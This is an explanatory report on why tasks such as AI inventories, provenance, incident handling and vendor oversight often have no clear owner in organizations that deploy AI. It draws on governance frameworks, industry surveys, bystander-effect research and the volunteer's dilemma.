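# AI risk responsibilities without an owner in organizations that deploy AI

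## What it means for an AI risk to have an owner

AI governance means deciding which AI an organization uses, on what terms, and who is responsible for what it does. Much of this work falls to organizations that don't build AI themselves. A hospital buys software that reads scans. A bank's employees draft letters with a chatbot. A city's payroll supplier adds an AI assistant to a program the city has used for years. Someone in each organization should know where the AI came from, keep a list of the AI in use, deal with its failures and monitor the supplier, but in many organizations nobody clearly has that job. The gap can be hard to see because a chart may show a name beside every task even when nobody is in a position to carry them out.

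### Deployers, providers and the departments between them

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes those who supply AI from those who use it. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A "downstream provider" builds a model, often someone else's, into its own system. Under Article 25, a deployer can count as the provider of a high-risk system if certain conditions are met, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

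A hypothetical insurer licenses a tool that sorts each new home or motor claim into one of three queues: pay quickly, handle normally, or check for fraud. The vendor built the tool on a language model that it rents from an AI laboratory. The vendor later replaces that model with a newer one and mentions the change in its release notes. The tool's name, screens and price stay the same. Over the next month, the tool sends noticeably more claims to the fraud queue, and some customers with honest claims wait weeks for their money. The insurer is the deployer, the vendor is the downstream provider of the tool, and the laboratory is the provider of the underlying model.

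Inside the insurer, as in most large organizations, many groups are involved with the tool. IT connects it to the claims system and keeps it running. Security guards it against intruders and leaks, while the privacy staff check that the company may lawfully use customers' personal data this way. Procurement chooses suppliers and negotiates with them, and legal reviews the contracts and advises on the law. The risk function tracks what could go wrong across the company and challenges managers about it. Internal audit independently checks whether the controls work and reports to the board. The claims department is the business unit that wanted the tool, uses it every day and benefits from it.

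*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes oversight in real organizations as scattered in much the same way, across strategy, risk, legal and engineering teams. There is often no single route for escalating a high-risk project, and business units may handle incidents without sharing what they learned.

### Four things that "responsible" can mean

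People will give different answers about who at the insurer is responsible for the model swap, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made this point in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who lost his ship. In the passage, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, the captain holds the winter storms responsible, the courts find him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is also morally responsible for the deaths. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) apply Hart's approach to AI and distinguish causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. Other lists divide responsibility differently. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), for instance, cites one made up of answerability, blameworthiness,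 liability and attributability.

The useful starting point for ownership is duty, meaning a task that is part of someone's role before anything goes wrong. At the insurer, this might be reading the vendor's release notes and testing the tool after each change.

Answerability is the obligation to explain the result to someone entitled to ask. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. If the head of claims sends the board a monthly chart and no director can question it, the board is not holding the head of claims to account.

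Legal liability is different because the law allocates it, and does so differently in each country. A court might order the insurer to compensate customers even if no employee did anything wrong. Blame comes after the event. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) puts answerability before blame, so the person in charge first owes an answer and becomes exposed to blame only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer an excuse. The head of claims might have a good answer, for example, that the vendor had promised in writing that the new model would sort claims exactly as the old one did.

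An organization can assign duty and answerability in advance. It can shift some of the cost of liability by contract, but it cannot abolish liability by internal decision. People will find someone to blame after a failure whether or not anyone had the duty, so a manager losing their job is weak evidence that the task had an owner beforehand.

### The test of ownership

A task has an owner when a named person has the duty to carry it out or see it done, the authority to make the decisions it requires, the information to make them sensibly, and the resources (money, time, staff) to act on them. That person must also answer for the result. All of these are needed because a person can have some without the others. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that someone may have authority but little information, contribute expertise without authority, or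 have to account for a process whose design they cannot change.

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a role that comes close to meeting this test. The paper presents an "hourglass model" of AI governance, developed with companies and tried out at a large Finnish financial firm. The model translates laws, principles and outside pressure, through the organization's strategy and values, into concrete tasks for each AI system. One task is to appoint an "AI system owner", who oversees decisions about the system's development, deployment, operation and retirement. The owner should know enough about the system to weigh its risks against its rewards, and should have adequate authority and resources to keep it within the organization's values and risk tolerance. The owner should also ensure, for example, that the organization documents the system's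 data sources and has the right to process the data. The model also includes an "algorithm owner", even for algorithms bought from vendors, and a "head of AI" who provides overall coordination.

In the hourglass, a system owner looks after one system. A list of all the AI in a company covers many systems, so somebody like the head of AI would have to maintain it. Mäntymäki and colleagues also treat accountability as "front-heavy", meaning that organizations work on it at the design stage rather than managing and monitoring it continuously, as they do data or algorithms. That seems a poor fit for bought-in AI. The insurer's trouble, for example, started long after design, with a change that somebody else made.

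Porter and colleagues add that an assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of an engineer whose orders to deliver on time conflict with the duty to make the product safe. A claims manager whose bonus depends on fast processing might formally pass the ownership test and still be the wrong person to decide whether to switch off the sorting tool.

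### Four tasks that cross departments

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of data, a model or an output, and somebody has to keep track of it. At the insurer, the data team knows which claim files went into the tool, legal knows what the customers agreed to, and the vendor knows which model is running. Only the claims handlers see what happens to the outputs, which they may paste into letters without noting where the words came from.

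An AI inventory is a maintained list of the AI a company uses, with the purpose, owner, source and status of each entry. An entry normally describes a use case, which is one application of AI to one business purpose and may involve several models. Procurement knows what the company buys and IT knows what it installs, but they may both miss a free chatbot that an employee opens in a browser, or a new AI feature in a program the company already owns. The chatbot is an example of "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without management's approval or knowledge.

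Handling AI incidents means noticing, containing and learning from events in which the use of AI causes harm or nearly does. This definition is broader than the AI Act's "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The insurer's delayed payments might well not qualify as a serious incident. They would not set off a security alarm either, since no one broke in. The first signs would be complaints to customer service, the cause would have to be found in the claims data, and the vendor would have to fix the problem.

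Overseeing vendor AI means checking AI that comes from suppliers, both before purchase and for as long as the organization relies on it. This includes AI features in ordinary software and AI tools that contractors use. Procurement holds the contract, but most of its work ends once the contract is signed. The claims department sees how the tool behaves but may not know that a model changed.

General lists of AI responsibilities can miss some of the tasks a deployer needs to assign. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the AI governance literature, recommends a responsibility matrix covering model design, data stewardship, validation, deployment approval, operation, audit, incident response, redress for users and notification of regulators. This list is sensible for somebody building a system, but it leaves out the inventory and watching suppliers, the two tasks a deployer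 most needs to include.

### A full chart with no owner in it

The matrix that most organizations would reach for is RACI, a grid with tasks down the side and people or teams across the top. Each cell marks a role. Responsible people do the work, the Accountable person owns the outcome, colleagues give advice when Consulted, and others simply hear about it (Informed). The central rule, in the Project Management Institute's *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026), is that several people may be Responsible for a task but exactly one is Accountable. The invented insurer's chart might look like this:

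| Task | Claims | IT | Procurement | Risk | AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the vendor's changes to the tool | R | R | I | C | A |
| Approve continued use after a change | R | C | I | C | A |

Every row in the chart has one A, so the chart appears to follow the rule. But the A belongs to a committee that meets quarterly, has no budget and can only advise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "a council that can recommend but not decide is a committee". Claims and IT share the reviewing, so each can reasonably assume the other is doing it. The vendor sends its release notes to a contract manager in procurement, whom the chart lists only as someone to inform. Nobody in the chart both hears about the vendor's changes and has the duty and power to act on them.

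Even a better chart works only if people read it the same way, and they may not. Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026), in *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, asked 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years which role had the final say. Half chose the Accountable person and half the Responsible one. One partner said the two words are the same in his language, and Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability". Experts also define the Responsible role differently. The Project Management Institute says this person does the work, while Greer and colleagues say this person helps the Accountable one reach a decision. Their article also describes an e-commerce company whose managers built spreadsheets with thousands of rows, each with its own RACI, which the teams opened only once. These are anecdotes from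 advisory work, with no count of how often the method succeeds, but other consultants have similar complaints. McKinsey's *The limits of RACI* lists the lack of a clear decider among the method's pitfalls, because too many people end up with a vote or a veto.

The three lines model sorts an organization's roles differently. In 2020, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, set out the version that many companies still know. The first line delivers products and services and manages the risks that come with them. The second line offers expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management and gives assurance to the board. On July 8, 2026, the IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the 2020 paper with a version that puts more emphasis on accountability and is written mainly for the board. According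 to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the new version also covers overlapping responsibilities and outsourcing.

The insurer's model swap fits all three lines. Claims manages the risk, the risk function challenges claims, and audit checks both. But IT is also in the first line, so the framework does not settle whether claims or IT should read the release notes. The IIA paper leaves the assignment of roles to management and the board, so this is hardly a defect. It treats the lines as kinds of role rather than boxes on an organization chart, and it allows companies to blend the first two. Problems arise when a company assumes that sorting roles into lines also assigns them to departments.

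The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, recalls IIA leaders explaining that the original 2013 model was meant to describe internal audit's relationships with others, not to be a governance framework for organizations to adopt. Marks thinks the 2026 wording blurs the lines further. Information security, for example, runs controls and advises others on theirs, so it could belong to either of the first two lines. Better coordination would catch some missed risks, but the IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to integrate their organization's assurance work.

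### Three ways to have no owner

The simplest failure is that nobody has the task. No one at the insurer ever had the job of reading release notes, perhaps because the company wrote its job descriptions before it bought any AI. Appointing someone can fix this, provided that the appointment also meets the rest of the test.

Sometimes several people each claim a task, and the result can be the same as when nobody does. Greer and colleagues describe a medical technology company where the chief executive, the head of human resources and the business unit leaders all believed that they owned decisions about headcount. "Headcount" covered several decisions, and once the executives had separated the budget, the overall size and the individual hires, each had an obvious owner. Decisions about vendor AI may well need to be separated in the same way, since buying a tool, testing its updates and suspending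 it are different decisions. Where two departments still both claim a decision, or both avoid it, the Project Management Institute advises that somebody senior must choose between them, preferably before an incident forces the choice.

The hardest failure to spot is a named owner who lacks control. Suppose the insurer makes its head of claims the owner of the sorting tool, in writing and with the board's approval, but its contract with the vendor gives it no right to advance notice of a model change, no way to stay on the old model and no access to the vendor's test results. The head of claims is now responsible for the tool and will certainly be blamed if it fails, but even a more diligent manager would have no more control over it.

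*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to argue that in some arrangements nobody can answer for a risk, however hard people try. It calls much of the literature too optimistic, because researchers usually treat gaps in accountability, including the problem of many hands (so many contributors that no one person seems responsible), as obstacles that better standards and audits can remove. Its test case was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which met 17 of the 20 conditions on the paper's list. In one public incident, nobody could identify the operator of an OpenClaw agent.

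An insurer with a contract and a known vendor is in a very different situation, so the OpenClaw result probably applies to it only in part. Their argument also holds only while the arrangement stays as it is. The insurer could give the head of claims something to decide by negotiating for notice of model changes and the right to delay them, or by keeping a manual queue ready so that it can turn the tool off.

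## How often AI governance has no owner

Most surveys on who is responsible for AI cover "AI governance" as a whole, and few cover provenance, the inventory, incidents or vendors separately. In the most direct survey, about one company in six had no single executive accountable for AI governance. Other surveys suggest a lack of ownership is much more common, but their questions and respondents differ, and nearly all of the sponsors sell services that would help with the problem.

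Most of the numbers come from five surveys from 2026. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on IANS and Artico Search's survey of security chiefs. *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026) reports on Pearl Meyer's survey of directors and executives. Schellman (2026), EY (2026) and IBM (2026) each published their own surveys. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), by an AI governance adviser in Sydney, summarizes EY's.

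| Survey | Who answered | Number | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | Chief information security officers | 514 | Security research and advice; executive searches |
| Schellman | US professionals involved in AI governance, at companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue | 525 | Compliance assessments and certification |
| EY | Senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion | 202 | Auditing and consulting |
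| Pearl Meyer | Directors and executives | 108 | Advice on executive pay and leadership |
| IBM | Senior technology executives across 33 geographies | 2,000 | Cloud computing, AI and consulting |

### Companies with no accountable executive

IANS and Artico added AI questions to their security benchmark for the first time this year, and put them only to chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives who protect a company's systems and data. Hinton reports that between 15% and 19% said no single executive is accountable for AI governance. The share is similar at companies of every size.

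The owner does change with company size. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, the CISO most often has primary accountability (26%), followed by the chief information officer, or CIO, who runs IT (20%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, the CIO leads with 38% and the CISO drops to 11%. Above $10 billion, a chief AI officer or head of AI comes first with 22%, ahead of the CIO (18%) and the CISO (7%). Only 73 of the CISOs worked at companies that large, so the gap between 22% and 18% amounts to about three people. These three jobs account for less than half of the answers in that group. About a third of the largest companies seem to have put somebody else in charge, so an outsider can't guess from job titles whom to call about a problem.

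Companies have been quicker to appoint someone for AI security. Among those with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% have a head of AI security, although most combine the role with another leadership job. The role is useful but narrower than AI governance, so the person in it might never have heard about the insurer's delayed claims, for example. Only 21% of companies that size, and 9% of smaller ones, have fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. That is weaker evidence of a gap, because an ordinary audit or risk committee can also oversee AI.

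AI governance may lack an owner more often at lower levels of an organization. In a March poll of leaders at technology companies, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight. This is a share of projects, not companies, and it must be partly guesswork, since respondents were estimating how much happens without formal permission. A department head may be managing such a project carefully, but if nobody outside the department has approved it, probably nobody outside is checking it either.

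### Boards and executives who name different owners

Pearl Meyer asked directors and executives in February and March who is responsible for AI, and only the directors largely agreed. According to Gerut, 90% of directors said that the C-suite (the chief executive and the other most senior executives) and their direct reports are responsible for leading on AI. Among the executives, 32% named the C-suite as a group, 27% individual business leaders, 22% the level just below the C-suite, and 17% the heads of functions such as HR, finance and legal.

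Directors and executives disagreed less than it appears. The answer that 90% of directors gave covers two of the executives' four options, and 54% of executives chose one of those two. Heads of finance and legal are also often members of the C-suite. There were 108 respondents, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people at most.

The more serious problem is that the most popular answers don't identify a specific person. "The C-suite and their direct reports" could easily be 50 people at a large company, and a director who wanted to know why the insurer's tool was delaying honest claims would still have to work out which of them to ask. Pearl Meyer also asked about AI strategy, and the person who decides where a company should use AI may not be the one who keeps the list of where it is used.

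Brad Jayne, who co-wrote Pearl Meyer's report, thinks AI has merely exposed an older problem, that senior executives often don't work as a team. Every director in the survey called the senior team cohesive, but a third of the executives disagreed. If Jayne is right, appointing an AI owner would leave the underlying problem in place. However, Pearl Meyer advises on leadership, so one would expect it to favor this explanation.

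ABBYY, which sells document-processing software, commissioned a survey of 200 senior managers at UK businesses and found them divided over who should ultimately be responsible when AI produces harmful or incorrect outputs. Gaetano (2026) notes in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* that studies of who gets the blame have also produced a wide range of answers, including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

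### Owners who cannot see or stop the AI they answer for

In a survey IBM ran with the research firm Oxford Economics between January and April 2026, two-thirds of technology executives said they are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control. In the UK and Ireland, 62% of 130 respondents said the same (IBM, 2026).

"Fully control" is a stricter standard than ownership, which requires only enough authority, information and resources to do the job. A CIO doesn't fully control the company's payroll vendor, for example. IBM also reports that 70% of the executives said teams across the business deploy technology faster than IT can track it. That figure is more telling about ownership, because an owner can't do anything about a tool without knowing it exists.

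The same gap in knowledge makes some of IBM's other numbers hard to trust. Respondents' organizations reported an average of 54 incidents in the past year involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. IBM counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. If IT cannot track everything the business deploys, the true number is probably higher. IBM also reports 25% fewer incidents at organizations that build controls into their AI systems, but those organizations may differ in other ways.

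Neely reports that 98% of the companies in EY's September survey have a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admit that they cannot detect unauthorized AI agents in their systems. Some of the other 74% may overestimate their detection, since they would not know about agents they had missed. Among the 91% that are testing or using agents, about half have not updated their governance to cover them. And 36% have had an AI incident with material negative effects.

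EY also found that 47% of respondents know their organization has bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). A company counts even if it did this only once in hundreds of projects, so the figure gives little idea of how often it happens. The figure also leaves out bypasses that respondents never heard about. Whoever ran the process at these companies had a policy but could not always enforce it.

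Formal reviews seem to give owners some power. Among organizations that formally review AI deployments, 92% found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, but the result is plausible because a review that couldn't delay a launch would be easy to ignore.

A larger EY survey, also with Oxford Economics, reached 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Of these, 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), published on December 3. Only 6% had the means to monitor, detect and recover across most or all of their agents. Most organizations that give agents this authority must therefore lack at least part of what an owner would need to supervise them.

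In Schellman's survey, 42% of organizations leave decisions about buying and adopting AI to the CIO or head of IT, 16% to a chief data or AI officer and 10% to the chief executive. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) argues that in most of these organizations one person both approves a tool and answers for any harm it does, and so has a reason to rate its risks as low. The concern is fair, and it resembles the conflict of duties that Porter and colleagues describe, but the figures are about purchasing. A CIO who approved the insurer's sorting tool two years ago may have no part in testing its updates, which would leave the model swap without an owner even though the company has a clear buyer.

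An owner also needs someone to report to. Only 54% of the organizations in Schellman's survey regularly report on AI governance to their board or an equivalent body, and only 36% of boards regularly discuss third-party AI. One in three organizations counts vendor AI among its top concerns, while 69% are confident that they can govern AI inside tools they did not build. If vendors rarely disclose what AI their products contain, as Schellman states, some of that confidence is probably misplaced. Funding seems to be less of an obstacle. According to CIO Dive, 90% of respondents said their organization had allocated money to AI governance, although those budgets may be too small.

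### What 2,972 companies disclose

For *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, the foundation's staff collected annual reports, policies, web pages and other public material from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model then used these documents to fill in a standard questionnaire. It gave an answer only where a company had stated something explicitly, and entered "insufficient information" where a statement was missing, incomplete or ambiguous. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample.

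| What companies publicly report | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts of AI to a responsible person or organization | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy ensuring that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
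| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal registry of AI models | 2.7% |

The bottom row means that about 80 companies disclose a registry. Some of the other 97.3% may have one too, because the study measures only what companies publish. A bank, for example, might keep a careful list of its models without disclosing it. All the companies were invited to check and add to their entries, but the report thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so the results come almost entirely from public documents.

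Companies' disclosures can also change faster than their practices. An earlier EY study of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, found that the share disclosing AI as a focus of board oversight rose from 16% to 48% in a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many boards probably did become more active in that time, but some of the increase may just be companies writing down what their boards already did, or giving it a new name.

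Comparing the rows is a little more informative than looking at the levels, since companies' silence affects every row. Companies report oversight by a board or committee far more often than they report a registry or a way to trace harm to somebody. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO take this as a sign that strategy may not be reaching day-to-day operations. They also acknowledge that board structures are easier to formalize and communicate than operational processes, which would produce the same pattern even where those processes are sound.

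The figures also depend on wording. A model registry best suits a company that builds models. A deployer that buys all its AI might instead keep an inventory of use cases, which an outside reader would not necessarily count as a registry. The 15.4% figure is more relevant to ownership, but it covers tracing an impact to a responsible "person or organisation", and that organization could be a vendor. The insurer could meet that description by pointing to its supplier, even if nobody at the insurer is responsible for the sorting tool.

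Unlike the other sponsors, the foundation and UNESCO do not sell governance advice, but they do promote a voluntary disclosure scheme. Their sample skews toward large companies, as do those of Schellman and EY. Organizations like the hospital or city government described earlier would hardly appear in any of this evidence, and small organizations may well be worse off. In the UNESCO study, 16.4% of companies with a market value of $50 billion or more report independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest companies.

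### Why the figures disagree

People tend to name their own function when a survey asks who is responsible for AI. In Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, 96% of 650 CISOs said they were responsible for AI governance and risk management. Among CISOs surveyed by IANS and Artico, only 7% to 26%, depending on company size, said they had primary accountability. Both results can be true because being responsible differs from having primary accountability, as in a RACI chart. If a survey of lawyers or privacy staff used Splunk's wording, most of them might well claim AI governance too.

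"Owns AI governance" is also much vaguer than "keeps the AI inventory". Executives may take it to mean writing the policy, approving purchases or dealing with regulators, and survey results vary with the interpretation. EY found a formal policy at 98% of the companies in its sample, while BSI (2026), the British standards body, cites its own 2025 finding that 24% of business leaders reported an AI governance program. The gap may partly reflect the different groups of companies and the year between the findings, but a program also requires more than a written policy because people have to carry it out.

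Survey results on audit confidence are also hard to compare. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), 74% of respondents said their organization could pass an AI compliance audit today, though only 27% called their AI governance program fully mature. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 senior business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Both results can be true, because someone can expect to pass without being strongly confident, but if the surveys had asked the same people, at least half would have had to give both answers. Schellman's respondents also all worked on AI governance, so they were partly assessing their own work. Such a sample will tend to miss organizations where nobody does this work.

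Some of the firms behind these surveys may benefit financially from the findings. Schellman assesses compliance and finds that too few people check the executive who buys AI. Pearl Meyer advises on leadership and finds that leaders don't work as a team. IBM recommends building controls into AI systems, and EY finds that formal reviews catch problems. Sponsors choose the questions and decide which answers go in the headline, though this doesn't make the numbers false. The IANS result is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't match what IANS had argued earlier. In April, IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argued that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO", but an IANS survey six months later found that CISOs at the largest companies seldom have primary accountability for it.

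### When shared responsibility is no gap

Peter Thies, who co-wrote the Pearl Meyer report, told Gerut that ownership does not worry executives much, since "a lot of people actually have something to do with it". Only 22% of the executives put clear ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in being ready to deploy AI, compared with 45% of directors. Nobody expects one person to answer for everything a company does with spreadsheets, and AI also affects HR, finance, legal and the business units. An executive who calls AI a shared responsibility may therefore be describing the company correctly.

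The IANS figure of 15% to 19% counts companies whose CISOs said no single executive is accountable for AI governance, so it could overstate or understate the share of companies with unowned tasks. A company could give the inventory to someone in IT, vendor checks to someone in procurement and incidents to someone in risk, each with the authority, information and budget to do the job. All of these tasks would have an owner, but the CISO would still have to tell IANS that no single executive is accountable. A company with a chief AI officer, on the other hand, would count as having an owner even if nobody there reads release notes.

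The objection is much weaker against the figures on whether companies can track their AI. If sharing responsibility worked, somebody would know which AI was running, but 70% of technology executives surveyed by IBM said that deployment outpaces what IT can track, and a quarter of EY's respondents could not detect unauthorized agents. Inadequate tools are partly to blame, but buying better ones takes somebody whose job is to notice the problem and ask for the money.

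Schellman accepts part of the objection in its proposed remedy, which would keep one executive ultimately accountable while IT, security, legal, procurement and the business units each contribute what they know. It is unclear whether one executive can answer for AI across a large company, and separate owners for separate tasks might work just as well.

The 15.4% figure measures how many companies disclose that they can trace an impact to somebody responsible, so it cannot settle how often AI governance has no owner. If it measured practice, it would be the best evidence on this question, because a company that divides responsibility well should be able to tell whose part failed. A better survey would ask companies who keeps their AI inventory and who watches each vendor, then ask those people what they can decide. None of the figures above comes from questions like these.

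## Diffusion of responsibility, from bystanders to employees

One explanation for unowned tasks is diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology. When several people could deal with a problem, each may feel less obliged to do so. At the insurer, the claims handlers, the contract manager and IT could all have reported the growing fraud queue, and each could have expected one of the others to do it. The idea comes from experiments on strangers in emergencies. Later research supports the claim that each person is less likely to act when others are present, but not the popular conclusion that someone in trouble is unlikely to get help from a crowd.

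### The seizure experiment

In 1964, the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments while an attacker killed Kitty Genovese, and that none had called the police. Later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but by then the story had prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to test whether the number of onlookers could itself explain why people don't help.

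Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, placed each student alone in a room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other speakers were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and in his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers varied how many others the student thought were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and find the assistant in the hall, up to a limit of six minutes.

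| Other bystanders the student believed were listening | Number of students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could also hear it. Darley and Latané suggested three reasons for the difference: onlookers share the duty to help, they share any blame for not helping, and each can suppose that somebody else is already helping.

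The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still undecided when the time ran out. Scores on personality measures such as alienation and Machiavellianism did not predict who would help. The students also said the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the results contradict this. A survey that asked employees whether they leave AI problems to their colleagues might therefore miss the effect completely.

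These figures describe individual students, but a victim cares whether anybody helps. In Darley and Latané's formula, if each of n bystanders helps with probability P, independently of the others, at least one helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. The formula gives an 85% chance that somebody had helped by the time the voice cut out with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. So help was about as likely from a group of five as from one bystander, even though each member of the group was less likely to help, but the group was slower. After 45 seconds, a single bystander had helped in about half of cases, while a group of five would not have helped at all.

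### Other reasons to stay silent

According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, Latané and Darley thought that a bystander must notice an event, then interpret it as an emergency, and then decide that they are responsible for doing something. Diffusion of responsibility affects the last step. Pluralistic ignorance affects the interpretation, because people who are privately worried see others who seem calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. Fear of being judged can stop even someone who believes there is an emergency and accepts that they should act, because they might look foolish if they are wrong.

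The intercom ruled out pluralistic ignorance, since no student could see or hear how the others reacted. Students could still fear being judged, and Darley and Latané believed that they worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment. But the students who thought they were alone had the same worry, so fear of being judged can't easily explain why they helped more.

Any of the three could keep office staff from reporting a problem. A claims handler might see colleagues working through a longer fraud queue than usual without comment and decide that it must be normal. Another might suspect the tool but not want to be wrong in front of the manager who bought it. A third might be sure there is a problem but assume that someone has reported it. Naming an owner removes only the third cause. The first handler needs last month's figures for comparison, and the second needs a manager who doesn't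 punish false alarms.

### Fights, cameras and safety in numbers

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled research since the 1960s, which had repeatedly found that people are less likely to help when others are present. The average effect was small to medium, and it was smaller when the situation looked dangerous. Danger made a large difference in an earlier experiment led by Fischer. According to the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with another person. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%.

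The meta-analysis therefore supported the original claim about individuals but found that the effect depends on the kind of emergency. Few failures at an organization that deploys AI are as obviously dangerous as a violent attack. The insurer's delays build up over weeks, and each one looks like an ordinary slow claim. If obvious danger overcomes diffusion of responsibility, diffusion may be strongest in undramatic problems like this one, although none of these studies tested people working in a claims department.

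Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied whether at least one bystander intervenes in a conflict, which is what matters to the victim. They used surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. Somebody intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by calming an aggressor, standing between the two sides or pulling one of them away. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1.

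This result contradicts the popular story that crowds don't help, but not the experiment. The recordings contained 16 bystanders on average and about four intervened, so the victim usually got help even though roughly three-quarters of those present did nothing. Philpot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether each person would have been more likely to help alone. They also used a broad definition of help, which included calming gestures, and many of their cameras covered streets full of bars. Someone intervened in nine in ten conflicts, however, so these limitations seem unlikely to mean that intervention is rare.

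### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which people leave a problem to each other simply because they weigh costs and benefits, without any guilt or confusion. Suppose that N teams at the insurer have noticed the longer fraud queue. If at least one team reports it, every team receives a benefit b. Each team that reports it bears a cost c, which is less than b. The teams decide at the same time, without talking to each other. Each would rather report the problem than have nobody report it, but would prefer that another team did.

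If every team were certain to report, each would do better to wait. If every team were certain to wait, each would do better to report. The only equilibrium in which all the teams behave alike is one where each acts with some probability that leaves it indifferent between acting and waiting. Let q be the probability that a given team does nothing. A team that reports gets b − c for certain. A team that waits gets b unless all N − 1 other teams also wait, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Setting the two payoffs equal gives:

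b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

q^(N−1) = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

Nobody reports the problem when all N teams do nothing, and the probability of that is:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the burden of reporting is a fifth of its benefit to each team (c/b = 0.2), a single team always reports, because the benefit exceeds the burden and no one else will report.

| Teams that could act | Chance that a given team acts | Chance that nobody acts |
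|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The last column rises towards 20% but never reaches it, for a reason given in the second line of the derivation. However many teams there are, the probability that all of a team's colleagues do nothing must equal c/b, since at any higher probability the team would rather act itself. Adding teams therefore gives no extra protection, because each team becomes just enough less likely to act to offset the addition. On average, each team ends up with b − c, the same as if it had done the job itself.

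Making reporting easier helps more than reducing the number of teams. Going from ten teams to five lowers the chance that no one reports from 17% to 13%, but keeping all ten and halving the effort of reporting lowers it to about 8%.

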